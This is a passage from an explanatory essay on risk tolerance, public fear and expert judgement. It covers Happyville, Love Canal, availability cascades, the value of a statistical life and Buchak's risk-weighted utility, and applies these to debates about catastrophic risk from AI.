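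In Nesse's terms, Jonas makes the possible loss so large that almost any chance of it justifies a precaution. But this reasoning works only if the precaution does little harm, and giving up a technology can be catastrophic too. In a comment under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson wrote that there are "enormous risks in preventing the building of powerful AI" as well as in building it. He was replying to a reader who imagined that AI might be civilisation's only remaining hope of dealing with climate change.

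Suppose that going ahead with a technology carries a chance p of a catastrophe that costs L, while giving it up costs C and carries a chance q of an equally bad catastrophe. Giving it up then pays only if:

p − q > C / L

If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% with a technology and 3% without it, giving up the technology makes the catastrophe more likely, however large the loss would be. Jonas's rule of giving bad prophecies priority over good ones doesn't help here, because both choices come with a bad prophecy. People would have to compare the two probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

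Jonas could reply that he judged gambles to avert a great evil much less harshly than gambles to win a great good, so he might allow a dangerous technology that people needed to survive. He could also ask for evidence that they do need it. Imagining a disaster that only AI could prevent doesn't make p and q equal, any more than imagining a disaster that AI could cause makes p large. His argument works best against technologies that people could give up without losing much, and the disagreement about AI is partly about whether it is one of them.

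### Explaining fear and calm by their origins

Some people try to settle whether fear is evidence of danger by explaining where the fear comes from. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. It undermines a belief by showing that the person would hold it whether or not it was true.

Aaronson gave such an explanation of his own calm. His friends in the San Francisco Bay Area kept asking why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" about AI. He restated their worry in words a medieval peasant could understand: an alien may soon become much cleverer than us, and we should destroy it before it destroys us, even if it has done nothing wrong yet. To him this sounded like the outlook of the bullies who had tormented him at school. He had escaped them by dropping out of high school and starting college at 15, and had later resolved to admire and learn from people cleverer than himself. Now he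 felt that his friends were asking him "to play the bully this time".

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He thinks chatbots like ChatGPT have given many people such a glimpse. He also argues that humanity's descendants would hold very different values even without AI, because cultures change about as fast as technology, which will soon change much faster. So he thinks people who fear an AI with alien values are mostly afraid of a change that would happen anyway.

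Two of Hanson's readers objected. One said that he and many of his friends welcome new technologies in general but think superhuman AI could well end the human race. The other pointed out that everyone dies in the scenario people fear most, an important difference from ordinary cultural change.

If Hanson is right about someone, that person's fear of AI is poor evidence of danger, because they would fear any great change, safe or not. But his explanation doesn't fit his first reader, who is more like the man who fears only 2% of safe technologies. Such a person's fear would be stronger evidence of danger, because he is so rarely afraid.

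The personal origin of someone's fear or calm does not show that it is mistaken. A man may fear his neighbour's dog only because another dog bit him as a child, but the neighbour's dog may still be vicious. If an observer raised her estimate of a technology's danger from 10% to 14% because someone was afraid of it, and then learned that the fear had an irrelevant cause, she should return to 10%, not drop to zero. If she had instead lowered her estimate from 10% to 2.7% because the person was calm, and then learned that the calm had an irrelevant cause, she should also return to 10%. In this example, learning the cause of the calm changes her estimate more than learning the cause of the fear.

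Learning where a feeling came from should therefore lower someone's confidence to the extent that she has been relying on the feeling. One test is whether she would have felt the same if the facts had been different. Aaronson's memories of school would have been the same whether or not AI was dangerous, so his calm is almost no evidence that AI is safe. He didn't present it as evidence, and he gave separate arguments for his view. One was that intelligence and good values tend to go together. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, so a superintelligent machine would be unlikely to care only about paper clips.

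Readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about his childhood. But it's the kind of argument a lifelong admirer of clever people would find convincing. If Brady is right about how emotions bias the search for reasons, Aaronson should check it more carefully than arguments that go against his feelings. Someone terrified of AI should be equally careful with arguments that intelligence has nothing to do with kindness.

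Besides his points about psychology, Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) that the sudden takeover people fear would require three rare things to happen together: a very large jump in technology, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a project that keeps it secret for a long time. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. One reader replied that a machine able to improve itself would bring about the first two together. If those two always came together, the chance of all three would be 1%.

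## Whether public policy should respond to public fear

Governments often have to respond to frightened citizens before anyone knows whether the danger is real. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) simplified the problem by making the danger almost certainly imaginary. He asked readers to imagine running environmental protection in Happyville, a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance, and every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed.

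The ten best risk assessors in the world have tested the substance, and several of them work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. They found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove it's harmless, but they would all stake their reputations on it. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully. But the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

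Portney asked what the yearly benefits of treating the water would be. Economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which puts the benefits at $1 million a year. If only prevented cancers count, the benefits are about zero.

The residents needn't be unusually cautious. American policymakers typically value a life at $10 million. At that value, paying $1,000 a year makes sense for someone who thinks the water has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her that year. The residents are acting as if the substance kills one of them every ten years. If the experts thought there was a 1% chance that the residents were right, the treatment would be worth only $10 a year to each resident. The $1,000 therefore reflects how large Happyville's residents think the risk is, and a director who treated it as a sign of low risk tolerance would misunderstand the problem.

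### Whose beliefs the director should use

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare two well-meaning directors. A populist director tries to make citizens as well off as possible according to their own beliefs, so he treats the water if the treatment costs less than $1,000 per resident. A paternalistic director uses his own beliefs, but he may treat the water too, because he has to consider how citizens will behave if he doesn't.

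For example, each resident might spend $300 a year on bottled water. The paternalist thinks this money is wasted, but he can't persuade anyone to stop. If treating the water costs $200 per resident and would get them to drink from the tap again, it saves each resident $100, even though it prevents no cancer.

It also matters who pays. If all 1,000 residents want the treatment and pay for it themselves, it's hard to see why the director should stop them. If only 600 want it but everyone has to pay, the other 400 are paying to relieve their neighbours' fear.

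In his second question, Portney supposes that a company put the substance in the water, that the $1,000 comes from a state-of-the-art survey, and that somebody has sued the company. He asks whether readers who put the benefits at $1 million would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages. A reader might let the residents waste their own money but hesitate to charge a company that much for a cancer risk nobody can find.

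### How a whole town becomes frightened

Portney doesn't explain how the residents came to share a mistaken belief. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this could happen without anyone being especially foolish. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. When people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an *availability cascade*, and they think it combines two processes.

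In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose a town's water is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident has some private evidence, such as a sick relative, that is right two times out of three. They give their opinions one at a time, and anyone who is torn goes with her own evidence. If the first two say the water is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence suggests that it's safe, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again.

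If the water is safe, there is a 20% chance that the town will settle on the belief that it's dangerous. The agreement of almost 1,000 people gives the director no more evidence than two of them had. If the townspeople had pooled all their private evidence, they would almost certainly have got the right answer. By the same arithmetic, a town with dangerous water has a 20% chance of settling on the belief that it's safe, so a calm public can be wrong for the same reason.

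In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately believe. Kuran and Sunstein therefore warn that even if 80% of Americans say they support a huge clean-up programme, it might not please a majority. They recommend anonymous polls, which should help with reputational cascades but won't help when people sincerely believe what they have picked up from one another.

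Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. From 1942 to 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. The town later built a school and more than 200 houses on and around the site. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976.

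Two years later, newspaper stories about residents' fears alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She went door to door organising protests and urged her neighbours to report every possible symptom to doctors and officials. The state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense. People who questioned the most alarming data risked being accused of aiding a cover-up. In 1980, the *New York Times* gave front-page coverage to a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Reviewers later judged the study flawed. A panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that May, a day after residents took two federal officials hostage.

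Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved the contamination ever posed a significant risk. That is a weaker claim than the one Portney's ten experts make about Happyville. Much of the reassuring evidence came after the evacuations, and in 1978, people who had just learned that their children's school stood on chemical waste had good reason to be afraid. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they are exploiting the availability heuristic themselves by telling such a vivid story.

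*Availability entrepreneurs* are people who try to start cascades. Gibbs was one, and so are companies that publicise outrageous lawsuits to limit what juries can award. Such people may be sincere, and they can do a lot of good. For example, if complaining about second-hand smoke makes a person look fussy, nobody wants to be the first to complain, and it may take an organised campaign to change that.

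### What it can cost to act on fear

Love Canal helped persuade Congress to pass the Superfund law of 1980, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years on cleaning up hazardous waste. By 1994, according to Kuran and Sunstein, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. If saving a life is worth $10 million, and we ignore inflation, the programme would have to save about 1,360 lives to justify that sum on health grounds alone.

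But not all of the $13.6 billion should be counted as a cost of mistaken fear. Federal officials were already drafting a law on abandoned waste before Love Canal became famous, and some of the other sites may have been much more dangerous. To estimate what the scare cost, a researcher would have to work out what Congress would have spent without it and which clean-ups were unnecessary.

Acting on fear can also cause deaths. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argues that people can't be cautious about everything, because precautions create hazards of their own. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that more people died on the roads as a result. To measure any such effect, researchers have to estimate from earlier years how many people would have died on the roads anyway. Drivers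 may also have been more distressed or distracted than usual, which could have caused accidents even if nobody had given up flying.

These travellers were making their own choices, so the example isn't a simple argument against governments responding to fear. A paternalistic official who expected frightened passengers to drive instead might introduce airport checks that did little to stop terrorists but persuaded people to fly. Like the water treatment in Happyville, the checks could be worthwhile because of how people would behave without them.

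Nuclear power is a clearer case of public policy, because governments decide whether reactors stay open. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and Germany brought forward the closure of its own. When coal or gas replaces a reactor, the extra air pollution can kill people, and higher electricity prices may cause deaths from cold by leading some people to heat their homes less. To estimate these deaths, researchers have to model which power stations would have run, and what electricity would have cost, if the reactors had stayed open.

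The deaths then have to be compared with the accident deaths that the closures prevented. Suppose closing a reactor leads to 20 extra deaths a year from pollution, and the reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a major accident. Closing it saves lives on average only if such an accident would kill more than 200,000 people.

Fear may not fully explain the closures, even if they led to deaths. Germany had first decided to give up nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima, and some opponents cared as much about radioactive waste as about accidents.

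### The case for letting experts decide

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, examined the gap between public and expert views of risk. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), an essay on Paul Slovic's research, Cass Sunstein concluded that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk, an argument he developed in a 2005 book, *Laws of Fear*. Writers like these propose giving more power over regulation to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure.

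Their argument relies on both the experts' superior knowledge and a claim about what people want. They think people would disown their mistaken fears if they had the time and ability to examine them, so an expert who ignores such a fear is giving people what they would want if they were better informed. In Happyville, the residents really want to avoid cancer, and the treatment won't help them do that.

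Sunstein is also pessimistic about explaining small risks to the public, because discussing them can worry people more even when most of the discussion is reassuring. He suggests that officials "change the subject" and wait for the fear to fade. That might work in Happyville, but it's dangerous advice for an official who may be wrong about the risk, since people who stop talking about a danger are less likely to notice new evidence of it.

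Experts may make the same mistakes as the public. Viscusi and Gayer argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that government policies often entrench people's biases instead of correcting them, partly because officials respond to public pressure and partly because they share those biases. Giving officials more independence would help with the pressure but not with their own biases.

Dealing with officials' own errors would require something like the checks that Kuran and Sunstein recommend, which include peer review of the evidence, cost-benefit analysis, and a public website where anyone can look up what scientists know about a risk. But Kuran and Sunstein don't want experts to decide everything. They don't think the government must put regulating bicycles ahead of regulating coal-fired power stations, even if that would save more lives. Citizens may have good reasons to care more about one risk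 than another, and Kuran and Sunstein think those reasons should count if they survive scrutiny and rest on accurate facts as far as possible.

### Which parts of a fear survive correction

Drawing on his own research, Slovic argues that when ordinary people disagree with experts about risk, they are often considering things that a count of expected deaths leaves out. These include whether the people exposed have consented, whether the danger falls on them fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once.

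Kahan (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that emotions help people work out which attitude to a risk fits their values. For example, some opponents of nuclear power object partly because they think leaving permanently toxic waste to future generations reflects badly on a society. Telling them that those generations will probably find a solution doesn't answer that objection.

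Kahan, Slovic and their colleagues tested whether feelings substitute for knowledge in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, but nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings did more to explain the opinions of people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and of people who read about it before answering. If feelings were a substitute for knowledge, they should have mattered less to these people's opinions.

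Kahan says the result isn't conclusive. People may have used the information to work out what they valued, or they may have picked out the facts that suited their feelings, which would be a bias. The result also fits poorly with the mixed evidence from Finucane and colleagues that people rely more on feeling when they are in a hurry.

The two sides debated each other directly in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answered a critical review of *Laws of Fear* by arguing that culture's influence on people's factual beliefs is itself a product of limited rationality. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk as products of limited rationality.

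Sunstein is right that a value can't make a false belief true. If the residents of Happyville think the water causes cancer because they distrust the government, their distrust may be justified, but the water is still safe. Kahan and Slovic are right that correcting the belief may not remove everything people object to. A director could try to separate the false belief from the other objections by asking residents what they would pay to remove the substance if they were convinced it was harmless. If it occurs naturally, many would probably pay nothing. If a company dumped it there without asking, some might still be angry and want it gone.

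That remaining anger could justify an apology, a fine or a rule against dumping, but not damages of $1 million a year, because that figure comes mostly from a fear of cancer. Someone who preferred 100 separate deaths to one accident that killed 100 people might also keep that preference after learning the exact odds. A person with a very low risk tolerance, like Ben in the example at the start, might keep theirs too.

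A fear that expresses a value doesn't automatically deserve a place in the law, because the value may be bad. Kahan gives the example of patients who are terrified of catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation. He suggests the patients' fear may express contempt for people they associate with AIDS. Citizens can debate whether a value is fair in a way they can't debate whether a chemical causes cancer, and experts on chemicals have no special authority on whether a value is fair.

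Those arguments can become bitter. In *Fear of Democracy*, the review Sunstein was answering, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) concede that avoiding this bitterness may be the best defence of Sunstein's approach, since cost-benefit analysis lets a government make decisions without declaring whose vision of society has won. Kahan's alternative is to present facts in ways that don't threaten people's identities. He reports that people who normally favour industry take climate change more seriously when nuclear power is offered as a solution, but admits it's an open question whether this can work as a general strategy. Portney's residents would be a hard test because they have already rejected the word of experts who work for a campaign against cancer.

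### Fear as a harm in itself

Even a mistaken fear is unpleasant to live with. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, points out that American agencies routinely count deaths, illnesses and injuries when they assess a regulation, but almost never fear. He proposes treating fear like a headache or a cough. An agency would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid a day of fear.

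Suppose each resident of Happyville is afraid of the water on 50 days a year, and the standard price is $10 a day. If the treatment would end the fear, this adds $500 to its value. The director's decision about a treatment that costs $600 per resident then depends on what he counts:

| What the director counts | Benefit per resident | Treat the water? |
|---|---|---|
| What residents would pay | $1,000 | Yes |
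| Cancers that experts expect to prevent | About $0 | No |
| Bottled water that residents would stop buying | $300 | No |
| Bottled water and fear-days | $800 | Yes |

The $500 shouldn't be added to the $1,000, because the amount residents would pay presumably already includes relief from fear. Adler doesn't think perceived risk should determine regulation. He treats fear as one cost among many, so a regulation that relieves it can still be too expensive.

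In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why the law forbids people to injure one another instead of letting them do it and pay compensation. Part of his answer is that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and then pay for it, everyone would be afraid, and compensating the victims would do nothing for people who were afraid but never attacked. The argument is strongest when the fear is accurate, as it would be in a society that allowed such attacks. It gives a regulator much less reason to ban a harmless substance that people fear.

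One objection to counting fear is that doing so rewards people for spreading it. If Happyville's residents were afraid on only 20 days a year, the treatment would be worth $500 per resident and the director would reject it. A campaign that raised the number to 50 days would change his decision without making the water any more dangerous. Adler's standard price would stop campaigners from inflating the value assigned to each day of fear, but not from increasing the number of days.

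Refusing to count the fear seems unfair to people who are suffering because of a campaign they didn't start. But a government that always pays to relieve fear is a bit like one that always pays ransoms. Each payment may help the people involved while encouraging someone to create more victims. The director could count the fear but reduce this problem by looking for the cheapest way to relieve it and considering what future campaigners will learn from his decision.

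An official should also check whether acting on the fear would reduce it. At Love Canal, the state's health commissioner tried to move 25 pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Lois Gibbs, a resident, demanded to know what the waste would do to everyone else if it could hurt those women and children. An official who treats harmless water to calm one town may likewise convince the next town that its water is poisonous.

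### When the experts disagree

The case for correcting the residents of Happyville depends on all ten experts agreeing. If five thought the water was harmless and five thought it was as dangerous as the residents fear, a director who gave each group equal weight would value the treatment at $500 per resident, even if he ignored the public's fear completely. That fear would be a smaller part of the problem, because he would have to weigh the experts against each other.

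Artificial intelligence is much closer to this second case. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction varied widely in the 2023 survey, and no record of past accidents can settle who is right. A government can tell a citizen that her estimate is far from the typical researcher's, but not that scientists have shown it to be wrong.

Experts can be caught in cascades too, so averaging the researchers' estimates wouldn't solve the problem. If most of them formed their opinions by listening to a few respected colleagues, 1,000 estimates might contain little more evidence than a handful. Experts may also keep quiet about views that would embarrass them at work. Companies can be availability entrepreneurs, since an AI developer may gain from reassuring its customers or from making its products sound frighteningly powerful. Officials should therefore ask how the experts reached their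 estimates, and give more weight to those reached independently.

People who say they are afraid of AI may be afraid of different things. A woman who fears for her job may be right or wrong about her own occupation, and employment figures will gradually show which. There is much less evidence for judging a fear that AI will escape human control. She may also object to a few companies taking risks with everyone's lives, and she could still object even if the risk turned out to be quite small. A government that tried to reassure her with a study of the job market would address only her fear about work.

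The unpleasantness of fear matters little if the danger is at all likely. Suppose that 100 million people are each afraid of AI on ten days a year. At $10 a day, that fear costs $10 billion a year. If avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, removing a 1% chance that AI kills them all that year would be worth $10 trillion, a thousand times as much. The two amounts would be equal if the chance were 1 in 100,000.

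Further research is also more useful for AI than in Happyville, where an eleventh expert's report would be very unlikely to change what the director should do about the water. With AI, an experiment that explained why well-informed researchers give such different estimates could change the policy, even if it made no one less afraid.

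## Whose risk tolerance should count when everyone bears the risk

A climber who goes up a mountain alone mostly risks her own life, so her risk tolerance seems the right one to use. If she ropes herself to other people, her fall could kill them too, and they may tolerate less danger than she does. An AI developer's decision could put eight billion people at risk, including some who would accept almost no chance of catastrophe.

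### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

As a passenger, Häggström would politely decline. He compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which hadn't come out when Häggström wrote. Häggström thinks three main differences give Altman more reason for restraint: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

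The second difference is less clear-cut, because the benefits of AI are larger too. If each of the four people in the taxi has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death would take a combined 1.6 years of life from them on average, about 40,000 times the combined 20 minutes they would save. Almost anyone would refuse, however bold, so the example is much better at showing why the driver should ask than at showing what people would say about AI.

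The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for a small group accepting a risk on everyone's behalf without asking them. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they still called for more research in their report. As Häggström points out, it is now clear that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time.

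Jones made a similar point about AI in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute where he is a senior fellow. He raised the possibility that entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance" and so may be more willing to gamble. Entrepreneurs may instead be unusually optimistic about the odds, as the earlier research comparing them with other managers suggests. In either case, competition could make the problem worse. If ten companies could build a system and nine thought it too dangerous, the tenth company's choice would still determine whether everyone faced the risk.

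### The value of a statistical life

Governments constantly make decisions that affect people's chances of dying, and economists have a standard way to base those decisions on people's own preferences. Suppose 100,000 people use a road, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on it this year. A safety barrier would remove the risk, and each of them would pay $100 for it. The barrier would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $10 million. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*:

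$100 / (1 / 100,000) = $10 million

The $10 million is the sum of what many people would each pay to avoid a very small risk of death, not a price anyone has put on certain death.

People needn't agree on how much the barrier is worth. If half would pay $50 and half would pay $150, the average is still $100. A government that taxed everyone $90 to build the barrier would overrule the first half, but each of them would be only $40 worse off by their own estimate, and they might gain from the next project.

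This method doesn't extend to extinction, partly because the compensation people require for a risk doesn't rise in proportion to its size. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a person would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death in return for 0.006% more consumption. To accept a 10% chance, which is 10,000 times as large, she would need her consumption to triple, whereas simple proportion would give an increase of only 60%. No increase would make her accept a chance above one in seven.

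The amount people would pay to avoid a risk is also a poor measure of whether they would refuse it. Someone who wouldn't accept a 1% chance of extinction for any amount of money can still pay only as much as she has to prevent it. If she has $50,000, an economist who averages payments will value her objection at $50,000, so her refusal will barely affect the result. If the economist instead averages the compensation people would need to accept the risk, her answer is infinite, which makes the average infinite and lets her decide for everyone.

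Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. At $10 million each, those deaths would cost $80 billion, so a company could claim that a product worth more than that to its users was worth the risk. Häggström thinks the 8,000 deaths deserve very serious weight, but he doesn't rely on this calculation alone, because philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that after extinction, people who lost from one decision can't gain from another.

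### Giving extra weight to the worse outcome

In expected utility theory, a person turns down a fair bet on money because extra money is worth less and less to her. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can also be cautious about utility itself. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, people don't have to weight a possible gain by its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, as Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defines it, the formula is:

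Risk-weighted expected utility = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the person's *risk function*, which determines how much weight she gives to that probability. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious.

Suppose a woman can have a utility of 8.5 for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so under expected utility theory she should take it. If she instead weights the probability by r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so she should refuse. The utilities already fully reflect how much she values each outcome, so she refuses because she gives extra weight to the worse outcome.

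With more than two outcomes, she starts from the worst and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. In Buchak's example, a man could leave a dull job with a utility of 4 for a start-up that gives him 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. He has an 80% chance of at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6 and a 1% chance of 7. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth:

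1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

So he should stay. Leaving has an expected utility of 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would slightly prefer to leave. For a bold person with r(p) = √p, leaving is worth 4.88.

Buchak allows a wide range of risk functions, but she thinks some are unreasonable even though they are consistent. Her example is a woman who never drives because she might have an accident, and so gives up many good things. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that a reasonable person might care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more.

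This kind of caution has a modest effect on how much risk of catastrophe people should accept. Aaronson's limit of 2% implied that a world with all the answers was worth about 1.02 times today's world. Someone who valued that world the same but used r(p) = p² would accept about 1%. Someone at Buchak's limit would accept about 0.8%, if her risk function also raised p to a power. In the example at the start, Ana would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and Ben only 0.1%. If Ana is risk-neutral, Ben would have to raise p to about the 51st power to explain the difference, which is far beyond what Buchak considers reasonable. He might have a risk function of another shape, but he more likely thinks the catastrophe would be much worse than Ana does.

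### Heat or ice

Buchak also has a rule for choosing on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk is unknown. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if he has a pulled muscle.

Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either heat or ice for herself but should choose ice for someone else, unless she knows he would take the risk of heat. Buchak's *Risk Principle* is that she should otherwise assume he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This attitude allows some risks, so she could apply heat if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

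Buchak treats attitudes to risk differently from tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy him chocolate, even though many prefer vanilla. But she doesn't think it would be enough to know that most people would risk the heat if a sizeable minority would not.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer that doesn't know how much risk the public would accept should be very cautious, even if its own staff are bold. Mogensen notes that Buchak also applies the rule to future generations, since nobody can ask them, and uses it to argue for a highly cautious climate policy.

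In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers a patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 18. She would lose an average of 1.8 years by gambling, so a risk-neutral patient would take the chance, but a cautious one might not. If someone else has to choose for her, that person might be free to apply any rational attitude to risk, or might have to apply either a particular one, such as risk neutrality, or the patient's own. Thoma finds none of the arguments for these views conclusive.

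Thoma also questions why the Risk Principle favours caution. According to Buchak, no reasonable person could complain that someone had been too careful on their behalf, within reason. But a man whose shoulder spasm kept hurting because he was given ice, the cautious treatment, could make that complaint. Buchak replies that every disappointment needs a justification, but people who end up badly off are owed a stronger one. This is plausible in the shoulder case, although it comes close to restating the asymmetry Thoma wants Buchak to explain.

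Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. If the patient values certainty itself, someone who gambles for her deprives her of it, even if she loses no years of life. But her caution may be only a means to what she wants. Thoma compares this to a shopper who always picks the lettuce on the left when two are identical. A friend who brought her the one on the right wouldn't be disrespecting her. Most people's attitude to dying is surely more important to them than that, but they might still let somebody bolder act for them.

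Governments often ignore attitudes to risk. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, points out that economists traditionally compare health treatments in a risk-neutral way, whatever the population's attitudes. By that method, Thoma's patient should take the gamble.

### When the group disagrees

A developer who surveyed everyone's attitude to risk would still have to combine the answers. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of a mountain. If the leader falls there, she will pull everyone down and injure them badly. She has no time to ask the others, but she knows them well. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would go on and three would turn back.

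Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice might harm people, the chooser should combine their attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight, but not a veto. A reasonable person might be so cautious that she opposes nuclear power, but Pettigrew thinks a government may still build reactors if the vast majority consider the benefits worth the danger.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain our judgment about the climbers differently. They think people want the leader to turn back because going on would expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Nobody objects when someone gives a friend a raffle ticket instead of the same value in cash, even if the friend might be cautious, because the ticket can't hurt anyone. Pettigrew has to make a special exception for harmless risks like this one.

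The two explanations could lead to different decisions if all eight climbers were bold. Under Pettigrew's rule, the leader could go on. If consent matters instead, she would need to show that the climbers had agreed to such risks, perhaps by joining the climb. Similarly, an AI developer could learn from a survey that most people would accept a 1% risk from AI and still not have their consent.

Combining people's attitudes to risk is also mathematically awkward. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) starts from two natural requirements: society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should prefer one gamble to another if everyone does. He proves that, if people's preferences among riskless outcomes stay the same, society can meet both requirements only by always copying one individual's attitude to risk.

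According to *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Simon Blessenohl found that people who choose for others with different attitudes to risk must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than an alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

For example, suppose Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Bob is bold, with r(p) = √p. A government tosses a coin under one of two policies, which give them these utilities:

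| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Ann 5, Bob 10 | Ann 5, Bob 0 |
| Policy 2 | Ann 10.5, Bob 5.5 | Ann 0.5, Bob 5.5 |

Policy 1 gives Ann a certain 5. She values her gamble under Policy 2 at 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, so she prefers Policy 1. Bob also prefers Policy 1, because he values his gamble under it at about 7.1 and Policy 2 gives him a certain 5.5. But Policy 2 is sure to turn out better. The two people get 10.5 and 5.5 instead of 10 and 5 if the coin lands heads, and 5.5 and 0.5 instead of 5 and 0 if it lands tails.

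The conflict depends on the assumption that it doesn't matter who gets which amount. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that the outcomes of Policy 2 aren't better, because Ann and Bob have changed places. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, who discuss a similar case, would rather give up the idea that people's preferences about risk show what is in their best interest. Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes has to favour a policy like the first, even though its outcomes are no better. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* proposes a solution based on the complaints each person could make. In a later paper, Pietro Cibinel argues that theories that don't simply promote welfare have their own problems. Some give one person's welfare more weight than another's because of their attitudes to risk, even in decisions that involve no risk.

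Ann and Bob's conflict arises because the same coin toss helps one of them and hurts the other, whereas human extinction would kill them both. If a policy made each of them better off in every outcome, both would prefer it, whatever their attitudes to risk. Blessenohl's problem is therefore more serious for decisions about who gains from AI than for decisions about the chance that it kills everyone.

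### When caution favours extinction

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes may seem a good way to protect humanity, but Pettigrew shows that it can have the opposite result. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily good human life:

| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion billion | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 thousand billion | About 99.9% |
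| Extinction within a century | 1 million | 1 in a thousand |
| Long and miserable | −10 billion billion | 1 in a billion |

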